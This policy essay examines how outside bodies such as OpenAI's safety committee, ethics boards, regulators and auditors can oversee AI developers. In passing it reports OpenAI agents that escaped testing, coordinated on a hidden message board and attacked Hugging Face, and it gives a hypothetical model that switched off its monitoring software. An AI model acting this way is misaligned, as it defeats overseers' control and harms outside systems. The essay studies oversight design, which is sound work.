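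Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial gave the critics more material. He said the public benefit corporation "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe its powers. Still, a chair who sees the Foundation mainly as a source of grants may be slow to use its authority over releases.

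The SSC's independence also depends on who its members are. The memorandum named Kolter as the first chair and barred the chair from the company's board, but it doesn't protect any member from replacement. If the Foundation's directors objected to Kolter halting releases, they could apparently choose another chair without changing the committee's formal powers.

The main reply is that a veto, like an adviser's threat to resign, can work without being used, because executives who expect a refusal will fix the model first. Kolter's testimony partly supports this, because requests for more data were enough to delay models many times. On this view, many halted releases would be a bad sign, because they would mean the company kept submitting models that weren't ready.

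But, as with threats to resign, a weak committee could leave the same public record as a strong one. In the invented example below, executives plan 30 releases, and six of the models need more safety work.

| | Committee that executives take seriously | Committee that usually gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Models fixed before the committee sees them | 4 | 0 |
| Models the committee delays until they are fixed | 2 | 2 |
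| Models released with the problem unsolved | 0 | 4 |
| Delays that the public hears about | 2 | 2 |

The public hears about two delays in each column, so one would need to know what happened to the other four models to tell which committee OpenAI has.

If safety teams added tests or moved a launch date because they expected questions from the SSC, their internal plans and messages should show it. Records from before the committee's review would be especially good evidence, because nobody would yet have needed to justify the outcome.

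The two formal delays would also be more informative if OpenAI disclosed how long they lasted, what they cost and what the executives had recommended. A delay that the executives already wanted is no evidence that the committee can overrule them. The most informative case would be one where the executives argued for a profitable release, the committee refused, and the company obeyed. That case would also show whether employees and investors, who defeated the board in 2023, would accept a decision about one model.

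The events before the Hugging Face break-in are another test of the committee. If it knew about the escaped agents and let the tests continue, it failed to use its power when it was needed. If nobody told the committee, its power may be adequate, but it didn't get the information it needed to act. Either finding would weaken the claim that the committee's existence alone keeps the company careful, because the people running the tests evidently didn't fear its reaction enough to stop.

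Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose much of this in the company's first annual report on its mission, including when the SSC used its authority and how it learned of incidents. The coalition also wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the SSC's contract would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner. A listing would make a halt more expensive, since the share price could fall the same day.

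Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". So far, outsiders have learned about the committee's delays only because its chair testified in Musk's lawsuit. California's suit may reveal more, since the state can demand internal documents.

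## Outside bodies backed by law or regulators

A company that creates an outside body usually keeps some way to weaken it. Meta can let its Oversight Board's funding run out, and Axon replaced its ethics board with a council led by an executive. But if a legislature, regulator or court requires the company to listen to the body, the company can't cancel that duty. A public authority with its own lawyers can punish a breach, so the body's members don't have to sue or resign.

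In the cost model, state backing can raise both the expected penalty (*pL*) and the cost of repeal (*R*). Companies can still lobby for a weaker law, ask a court to lift an order, or arrange their work so that the rule doesn't cover it. OpenAI's agreements with attorneys general are a mixed case, since OpenAI negotiated the terms but can't end the California agreement alone.

### Research ethics boards

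Most studies on people at American universities and hospitals need approval from an *institutional review board* (IRB), a committee that weighs the risks to participants and checks that they will give informed consent. Congress wrote these boards into law in 1974, after the press revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease.

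A study goes through the following steps:

1. The researchers send the board their plan and the consent form that participants will sign.
2. The board approves the study, asks for changes or rejects it.
3. If the board approves, the institution's officials can still refuse to allow the study. If the board doesn't approve, the officials can't overrule it.
4. The board reviews riskier studies again at least once a year, and it can suspend one that causes unexpected harm.

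The third step comes from section 46.112 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Review by Institution*), which covers research that federal departments conduct or fund. The Food and Drug Administration has a rule in the same words (eCFR, *Review by institution*) for studies of products it regulates, such as new drugs. An IRB therefore has a narrow veto.

The US government can impose severe penalties. In July 2001, it suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University after Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died in an asthma study. The university's own ethics board had approved the study, and a board's legal power to veto research doesn't help if its members fail to notice the danger.

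An IRB isn't quite an outside body, because most of its members usually work for the institution. Federal rules require at least five members, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution. The board's power comes from the regulation and depends very little on its members' independence.

The best-known evidence on consistency came about by accident, when Lee Green and colleagues needed approval from each of 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics to run the same low-risk observational study. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006) reports that one site exempted the study from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286, and the process used about 4,680 hours of staff time. Most of the changes boards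 demanded were to the wording of the consent form, and two boards insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants.

This was a single study from more than twenty years ago. It measured the burden the boards imposed but couldn't measure how many people they protect, since nobody can count the dangerous experiments that researchers never proposed. Since 2020, federal rules have required most multi-site studies to use a single board. This removes much of the duplication, but it hides disagreements between boards instead of resolving them.

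The record of institutional review boards (IRBs) suggests that a state can give committees a real veto over powerful institutions, but that the committees may then be slow and unpredictable. The comparison with AI developers is limited because an IRB judges a written plan with a known number of participants, whereas a developer can't list everything people will do with a general-purpose model.

Companies can also fall outside the rules. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to study the effect on their emotions. Cornell University researchers worked on the experiment, but the university's IRB decided that it didn't need to review it because Facebook had run it for its own purposes. A law that covered only federally funded AI research would likewise miss most of the leading developers' work.

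### The 2019 Facebook order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 settlement of the agency's privacy charges. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and change how its board oversees privacy. A federal judge entered the order on 23 April 2020, according to the FTC.

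The order created a privacy committee of independent directors, which must meet at least four times a year. Facebook's board can appoint or remove a member only if a separate nominating committee, also made up of independent directors, recommends it.

Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of Facebook's shareholder votes, could have undone this by removing the directors, so the order required Facebook to amend its certificate of incorporation. Removing members for their good-faith work on the committee now takes a vote of two-thirds of the voting shares, which is more than Zuckerberg controls, as a majority of FTC commissioners (2019) pointed out. Facebook may not change this clause while the order lasts, so Zuckerberg can't use his votes to remove it without violating the order.

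The order also requires an outside *assessor*, a privacy professional who inspects Facebook's privacy programme every two years for twenty years. Facebook chooses the assessor, but both the committee and an FTC official must approve the choice, and Facebook can't dismiss the assessor without the committee's consent. The assessor meets the committee every quarter without managers present. Facebook must give the assessor all relevant material that isn't legally privileged, and the assessor must give the FTC any supporting documents it requests, even confidential ones.

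The committee receives briefings, questions managers and reviews major privacy decisions, and it can remove the company's privacy compliance officers, according to the FTC. But the order gives it no veto over products, and wouldn't stop Facebook from launching a feature the committee disliked unless the feature broke one of the order's other terms. The order also leaves the directors' ordinary duties to the company unchanged.

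The 2012 settlement had also required outside assessments, but they worked badly. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC told the FTC that Facebook's privacy controls were effective, even though its assessment covered a period in which Facebook had learned that data on millions of its users had reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The stricter 2019 order barred the assessor from relying mainly on what Facebook's managers said.

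In May 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor, working under the stricter terms, had found gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme. The FTC accused Meta of breaking the order and proposed to ban it from profiting from minors' data. Meta disputed the accusations and went to court. Both sides had reasons to exaggerate, but the episode suggests that an assessor with better access and more protection is more likely to find problems. It's also some evidence that a protected committee doesn't guarantee a good privacy programme, since Meta's committee had existed for about three years. Nobody can know how Meta would have behaved without the order, and no other company has worked under the same terms.

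### Monitors

A *monitor* is an outsider placed inside a company, under a court order or a settlement with prosecutors, to check whether it is meeting its legal obligations. The monitor reports to the authority that imposed the arrangement. The company normally pays the monitor's fees and often sees the reports, but it can't dismiss the monitor for writing a critical one.

Apple had a court-appointed monitor for two years. In 2013 a federal judge found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices and appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to check its compliance with competition law. Apple objected to his rate of $1,100 an hour and to his requests to interview senior executives, but lost in court. In October 2015 the Justice Department recommended ending the monitorship. It said Apple had put proper compliance policies in place,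 although the company had never really cooperated with Bromwich.

An outsider can evidently work inside a hostile technology company when a judge is ready to enforce that person's access. DeepMind Health's reviewers, by contrast, had only as much access as the company chose to give them.

The wider evidence on monitors is thin. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2009 that the Justice Department had no measure of how well its settlements with companies combated corporate crime. Many monitors' reports stay confidential. A company that behaves well after a monitorship may have learned from the monitor, or it may just have wanted to avoid another prosecution.

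Monitors are usually appointed after a company has broken the law, which is a serious weakness if the first failure could be a disaster. An AI monitor would also have a harder job than Bromwich did, because AI researchers often disagree about whether a safety test is good enough, while lawyers broadly agree on what a competition compliance programme should contain.

### Europe's scientific panel

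The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many kinds of tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Act also created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. Members may not work for or have a contract with a model's developer during their term, and they must publish their interests (Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*).

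The panel's strongest power is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning about a particular model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes how one works:

1. The panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU, or that it meets the Act's test for *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" this test looks for if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.
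2. A simple majority votes for the alert, which must set out the facts and the reasons. If all 60 members vote, that takes 31.
3. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or request changes. It may also designate the model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as reporting serious incidents.
4. If the developer refuses to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

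For a developer with annual sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Under Article 93 of the Act, the changes can include withdrawing the model from the European market.

A third of the panel's members (20 of 60) can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, though the AI Office can refuse. The panel therefore doesn't issue orders to developers itself, but it can start a process that leads to an order.

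The panel was slow to start. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission's full powers began only in August 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during that year. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, ten months into that year (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

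The panel is too new to judge, and there is no known public report of an alert so far. The panel may not have issued one, or the Commission may be handling one privately, since members must keep the information they receive confidential.

### Independent verification in American law

American lawmakers have focused on *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private groups that assess whether AI systems are safe or whether their developers comply with the law. The proposals differ greatly in how much they require.

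| Measure | What it does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Has a state agency set criteria for designating IVOs, which developers may choose to use | Signed 9 September; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone else from conducting AI audits | Signed 9 September |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year | Signed in July; audits required from 1 January 2028 |
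| Virginia, SB 384 and HB 797 | Orders a study of a possible IVO system | Signed in April |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Sets up a voluntary pilot | Passed by the legislature in May |
| Great American AI Act | Would make large developers hire a federally licensed IVO every six months | Discussion draft, released in June |

An early version of California's SB 813 would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless a plaintiff suing over harm from the model proved otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Lawmakers dropped this presumption. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. The law also states that no developer has to use an IVO. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy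 and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she saw the two California laws as a first step towards a system with more required audits.

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of developers of the most advanced models (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so a developer might pay it to avoid an embarrassing audit, although the state could seek further penalties and refusing would look bad.

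The federal draft would give an auditor's findings the most force. If an IVO found that a model broke the rules or posed an imminent threat, it would notify the attorneys general of the US and participating states, who could ask a court to intervene, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, a group that promotes the IVO model. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued. But the draft would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. This could suspend the Illinois audits. A company that dislikes a state's law can therefore try to get Congress to override it.

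In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, jointly committed at the White House to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the arrangement as self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, a year before the Illinois audits start (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A voluntary promise can move faster than a statute, but a court could not enforce a moral commitment if a company dropped its auditor after a bad report.

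### Capture, box-ticking and delay

*Capture* happens when overseers come to serve the industry they oversee, perhaps because they hope to work for it later or depend on it for expertise. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

Outside bodies with state backing can still depend on AI developers. California's working groups on standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs) must include engineers from AI companies as well as safety experts, and an IVO may take money from the developer it assesses. When the research group METR investigated the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

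The state can make an overseer answer to someone other than the company. California forbids payments that depend on an assessment's result, and its agency must set up a procedure for suspending or terminating an independent verification organization (IVO) that has conflicts of interest. An advisory council that flatters the company faces no such risk of suspension or termination. But the agency could be captured by the industry, and its staff will probably know less about AI than the companies do.

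An audit can also become a formality. Illinois requires developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks, so an auditor who checked only compliance might have to pass a developer that followed a framework promising very little. The federal draft is meant to avoid this by having the IVO also judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. That is a better test, but it is much harder to carry out. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it's still very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

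Speed may be the most serious problem. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a developer releases a major model every two months, an annual audit will cover six models at once, and the oldest will have been in use for almost a year. Requiring approval before each release would avoid this, but if approval took as long as the median in the ethics board study, each model would be delayed by more than nine months.

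Lawmakers face the same difficulty when they write the rules. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says that early laws may lock in bad policies, while late ones may leave the public exposed.

Auditors who work with a developer all year don't have to review each release from scratch. They can examine the developer's tests, security and incident reports before a launch date is set, then check only what has changed. The federal draft would also let officials order an extra audit after a serious incident or a major change to a model. Ongoing audits seem more realistic than a full review of every release, but they require auditors who understand the developer's systems well, and those auditors tend to become close to the staff they work with.

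### Is a body with state backing still advisory?

Arguably, a committee whose refusal has the force of law is a regulator, not an adviser. This is true of an IRB when it rejects a study, but most of the other bodies have much less power over the company's decision.

| Question | Research ethics board | Facebook's privacy committee | EU scientific panel | Illinois auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions are covered? | Studies on people under federal rules | Oversight of the privacy programme | Risks from general-purpose models | A large developer's compliance |
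| What sets it off? | Each new study | Regular meetings and briefings | A majority vote | The yearly deadline |
| What follows if the company disregards the body? | The government can stop the research or its funding | Nothing, unless the company also breaks the order | Nothing, unless the Commission acts | Fines for refusing the audit |
| Who can enforce that consequence? | Federal agencies | The FTC and the Justice Department, through the courts | The Commission | The state's attorney general |
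| Who can repeal it? | Federal agencies or Congress | The FTC or the court | EU lawmakers | Illinois lawmakers, or Congress by overriding them |

An IRB's rejection is legally binding on the institution. The European panel only advises, and the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* calls it an "expert advisory body". Unlike a company's own council, however, the panel advises an authority that can give the developer orders. An auditor's report in Illinois is similar, because the law requires the company to obtain it but the attorney general decides whether to sue.

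The advantage of this division of labour is that the Commission has to answer to courts and elected politicians for a decision to withdraw a model. Experts can judge whether a model is dangerous, but nobody elected them, and mistakenly withdrawing a widely used model could hurt a lot of people. However, the Commission can also ignore a good warning because it fears a trade dispute or wants to attract AI investment. Outsiders could hold it responsible for that choice only if they knew about both the warning and the Commission's response.

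## Who selects, pays and informs the overseers

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has a stopping power that California can defend in court, but the public doesn't know whether the committee heard about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. A veto can be empty even when the law stands behind it, for the following reasons:

1. A veto changes what a company does only if the body uses it or executives expect it to.
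2. The body can use it only if its members learn of a decision in time and are willing to oppose it.
3. It can go on using it only if it survives the conflict, with its members, money and access intact.
4. The company often controls what the members hear, who they are and how long they stay.
5. The company can therefore empty the veto without changing a word of the document that grants it.

The claim about survival is the easiest to dispute, because a committee that blocks a disastrous release has still blocked it even if all its members are removed the next day. But members who expect to be removed may never vote to block anything, so most of the harm from insecure seats comes before any conflict starts. Executives might also fear a badly informed committee because it could discover a problem by luck, but that fear will fade as they learn how little the committee sees.

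Each protection in the table deals with part of the problem.

| Protection | What it means | What it helps the body do |
|---|---|---|
| Information rights | Members can see documents and question staff without managers' permission, and receive notice a fixed time before a decision | Learn of the decision in time |
| Independent selection | Someone other than the company's managers chooses the members | Oppose the company |
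| Independent pay | Managers can't raise, cut or withhold pay in response to a decision, as with Meta's funding trust | Oppose the company |
| Secure tenure | Members serve fixed terms and lose their seats only for misconduct | Oppose the company and survive |
| Its own staff | The body hires people whom the company can't reassign or dismiss | Understand what it receives |
| Freedom to publish | Members can announce their decisions and reasons without the company's approval | Make a refusal hard to reverse quietly |

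A body can have some of these and still fail because it lacks the others. DeepMind Health's reviewers had wide access and could publish, but they had no security of tenure. Security of tenure also has a drawback, since it protects members who are lazy or have poor judgment.

### From Anthropic's trust to its staff

Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't own a stake in the company. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the prospect of a job there could still influence them.

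Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee on 21 January 2026. Anthropic said in its announcement that the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) reported on 4 August that Cuéllar would be the company's first chief global affairs officer. According to Kahn, he left the trust to take the job after a little over six months.

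A trustee who thinks Anthropic's executives might offer her a job has a reason not to upset them. Suppose she believes she has a 10% chance of an offer worth $10 million more to her than her alternatives, and that leading a revolt against the chief executive would end that chance. Leading the revolt would cost her an expected $1 million, even though she owns no shares.

There is no public evidence that Cuéllar let the prospect of a job affect any decision. When he became a trustee, he already planned to leave the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in July and run two programmes at Stanford, which suggests he wasn't looking for a post at Anthropic. The more lasting concern is that the other trustees and their successors will know that a seat on the trust can lead to a senior job at the company.

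The usual argument for allowing overseers to have ties to AI developers is that very few people know enough to oversee one, and most of those people have worked with one. A rule against all such ties would have excluded Paul Christiano, for example, who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September. He is a former Anthropic trustee, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and advises the US Department of Commerce, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

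Weaker ties are even more common. Christopher Stubbs advised Harvard's largest faculty on AI until October, when he joined Anthropic's trust. As an adviser, he helped secure access to several companies' models, including Claude, as The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported in *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down*. Helping a university get access to a product gives someone little reason to protect the company that makes it, and a rule strict enough to exclude Stubbs would also exclude nearly all academics who use AI in their work.

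The scarcity of qualified people is a good reason to let former employees become overseers. It is a weaker reason to let overseers become employees, because the people who choose a trustee can read about her old jobs and decide whether they matter, but can't see which future job she hopes for. Anthropic could presumably also have found a global affairs chief outside its trust, since experienced lawyers and diplomats are less rare than alignment researchers.

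One remedy is a *cooling-off period*, which bars members from working for the company for a fixed time after they leave the oversight body. American law imposes one on senior bank examiners, who generally can't take pay from a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the regulator. A similar rule would have kept Cuéllar from joining Anthropic's staff until August 2027. In the example above, if a year's wait cut the chance of an offer from 10% to 2%, the expected cost of a revolt would fall from $1 million to $200,000.

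Anthropic's announcements of Cuéllar's and Bernanke's appointments don't mention a cooling-off period, though the private trust agreement may contain one. Such a rule would probably put off some good candidates, especially those in mid-career. The trust could pay former members during the wait, or adopt a milder rule requiring trustees to disclose any job talks immediately and stop voting. If it also published the date the talks began, outsiders could check which decisions came later.

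### Do independent directors act independently?

Research on ordinary company boards suggests that formal independence often isn't enough. *It Pays to Have Friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) examined the boards of America's hundred largest companies between 1996 and 2005. Under the conventional tests, which look for financial and family ties, 87% of the boards were independent. Only 62% were independent when social ties to the chief executive, such as a shared university or military service, also counted. The boards that were independent by both standards paid their chief executives less and tied dismissal more closely to poor results.

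Who was in charge when a director joined also seems to matter. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office. Boards with a higher share were less likely to dismiss the chief executive for poor performance, and they paid the chief executive more. The pattern held when only formally independent directors were counted.

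By that measure every outside director at Anthropic is co-opted, because Dario Amodei has led the company since it began. But co-option is a concern mainly because chief executives usually influence who joins their boards, and the trust chose three of Anthropic's current directors. The trust is an attempt to remove that influence, and its success depends on how independent the trustees themselves are.

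*Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (Ma and Khanna, 2016) uses unusually direct evidence, because listed companies in China had to disclose independent directors' objections. Directors were more likely to object after the chair who had appointed them left. Objections also clustered in the last 60 days before the chair or the director left. Many directors seem to have kept their doubts to themselves while they still had something to lose.

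None of these studies concerns safety, and they can't fully separate cause from effect, since a powerful chief executive may both attract compliant directors and be hard to dismiss. They are still a reason to ask who appointed an overseer and who decides whether she stays. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, but their fellow trustees choose who fills the seats, so the short terms give the company less influence over them than if executives decided.

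### The OpenAI firings

Even a determined committee can't oppose something it hasn't heard about, and much of what it needs to know comes from staff. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. On 8 October the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and gave their own accounts on X.

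Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI had let outside researchers examine internal records. The table lists the reasons that each of the three says the company gave.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason reported for the firing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator investigating the attack | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules as the investigation went on |
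| Mikita Balesni | The attack investigation, and work with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable | Talking too much to outside safety groups | He shared no company secrets, and board members and executives knew about the work |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-led the programme of *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported her mistake within minutes |

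OpenAI said its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company described a pattern of violations but gave no specifics, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

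Outsiders can't settle this dispute. The researchers have an interest in their version being believed, and they may not know everything the company found. OpenAI may be withholding details to protect people's privacy, or because its case is weak. Korbak says nobody gave him a written reason or told him which conversation was the problem.

The damage to oversight is much the same whoever is right about the firing. An OpenAI engineer who gets a question from METR knows that the company fired METR's main contact, but not what he did wrong, so her safest choice is to say as little as possible. Korbak and colleagues warned of this effect in a letter and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with its recommendations and doesn't fire people for raising concerns.

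### The letter's three addressees

The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which they said "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The Safety Advisory Group works inside the company. Under OpenAI's safety framework, it judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

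OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the Mission Advisory Council's membership, its powers or its relationship to the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee. The council's name is weak evidence that it only advises. None of the five questions about its authority has a clear public answer, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether writing to it could have any effect.

The letter also reached these bodies a week after the firings became public. OpenAI had said the SSC would oversee its investigation of the attack, but it isn't publicly known whether the committee heard beforehand that the company would dismiss two people who had worked on it. An information right could require the company to notify the committee before removing anyone from an inquiry the committee supervises. Managers could still dismiss someone for misconduct, but they would have to explain the dismissal to the committee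 first.

### Secrets and oversight

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. A detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment could help someone reproduce the attack. Outside evaluators may work with several developers and could reveal one company's methods to another, even by accident.

If all information reaches the committee through managers, bad news can get lost without anyone lying. For example, a warning that must pass through four managers, each with an 80% chance of forwarding it, reaches the committee only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

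The conflict is easier to solve than it looks for the SSC, because its members are directors of the nonprofit and already have to protect confidential information. An employee who tells them about a problem therefore hasn't leaked anything to outsiders. OpenAI could state in every confidentiality agreement that staff may give any information to the committee or people working for it.

Outside evaluators need more detailed rules. The company could list the systems and records evaluators may see, name someone to settle doubtful cases within a day, and keep a log of what staff share. If OpenAI had such a log for the METR investigation, it could point to any message in which Korbak broke the rules, or he could show that there was none.

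### Reporting channels and outside investigators

A *protected reporting channel* lets staff raise a concern with someone other than their manager, and the company may not punish them for using it. OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since April 2024. In a summary of its policy, OpenAI (2026) promises not to retaliate and recognises employees' right to go to government agencies, though it forbids them to reveal trade secrets in other ways.

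Reports of possible violations go to OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams, and some may reach the board's audit committee. The summary doesn't mention the SSC, which can halt releases. A warning about a dangerous test could therefore stay with staff who answer to executives and never reach the SSC.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee who sues need only show that the report contributed to the punishment.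 The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

These protections have gaps that matter for oversight:

- They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains servers and notices strange traffic may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law.
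- A catastrophic risk means one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Someone who found agents chatting on an improvised message board in May might not have had reason to believe that the danger was so large.
- The act protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. An outside evaluator such as METR isn't on that list.

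Because of the last gap, SB 53 probably wouldn't protect Korbak's conversations with METR in themselves, even if his account is correct. Quarterly reports can also arrive too late. The Hugging Face attack came about two months after the agents' first messages, so a director might not have seen a warning made in May until most of that time had passed.

Reporting channels also depend on an employee recognising a problem. Outside investigators can find problems that nobody has reported, or that staff have come to consider normal. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, showed how large the Hugging Face attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. They called their investigation "brief" and saw internal records because OpenAI chose to let them. On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. If OpenAI honours that promise, evaluators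 might notice another such message board while agents are still using it.

An investigator hired by the company may worry about losing future work. An investigator has less reason to worry if the committee does the hiring, paying and instructing, but the committee needs a budget to do so. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though it has hired people to work on its grants. The SSC's members serve part-time, and the escaped agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A member who spent ten seconds on each would need over 190 hours to review them all.

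### A veto with two days' notice

Suppose a safety committee must approve every major release. Two days before a planned launch, the launch team sends the committee a summary reporting that the model passed 38 of 40 safety tests and that engineers are "addressing" the other two. The full results show that in one failed test the model switched off the software monitoring it, and that a proper fix will take six weeks.

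The committee stops the launch only if it understands the problem by Thursday, votes to refuse, and has its refusal respected. The table multiplies invented probabilities for these three steps.

| Protections | Understands in time | Then votes to refuse | Refusal holds | Launch stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The veto alone | 10% | 50% | 80% | 4% |
| Freedom to publish | 10% | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| Independent selection and pay, and secure tenure | 10% | 80% | 90% | 7% |
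| Full test results, but still two days before launch | 25% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Full results 30 days before launch, and its own staff | 80% | 50% | 80% | 32% |
| All of these, and a channel for staff to contact the committee | 90% | 80% | 95% | 68% |

Because the chances multiply, the smallest one leaves the most room for improvement. Raising the chance that the committee understands the problem from 10% to 80% makes a refusal eight times as likely. Making its members perfectly brave would only double the chance of a refusal, from 4% to 8%. At a company whose committee sees everything but whose members all hope for jobs there, making members independent would take priority over giving them more information. Independence can also improve understanding, since independent members will probably ask harder questions and so learn more.

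Even a full veto may not get a committee the information it needs. The committee can withhold approval until it has seen everything, and OpenAI's committee has delayed models by asking for more data. But if the launch has been announced and customers are waiting, a committee's members would have to defend an expensive delay without evidence that anything is wrong. Some committees would do that, and others would approve the model and ask for a better summary next time.

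It would be easier for the committee to get more time if, under the rules, approvals weren't valid until 30 days after it had received the full results. Late results would then delay the launch automatically, without anyone having to vote against the executives, so the company would have a reason to send them early. A developer that updates its models every two weeks couldn't wait 30 days each time, so the rule would have to cover only major changes, and someone other than the launch team would have to decide which changes are major.
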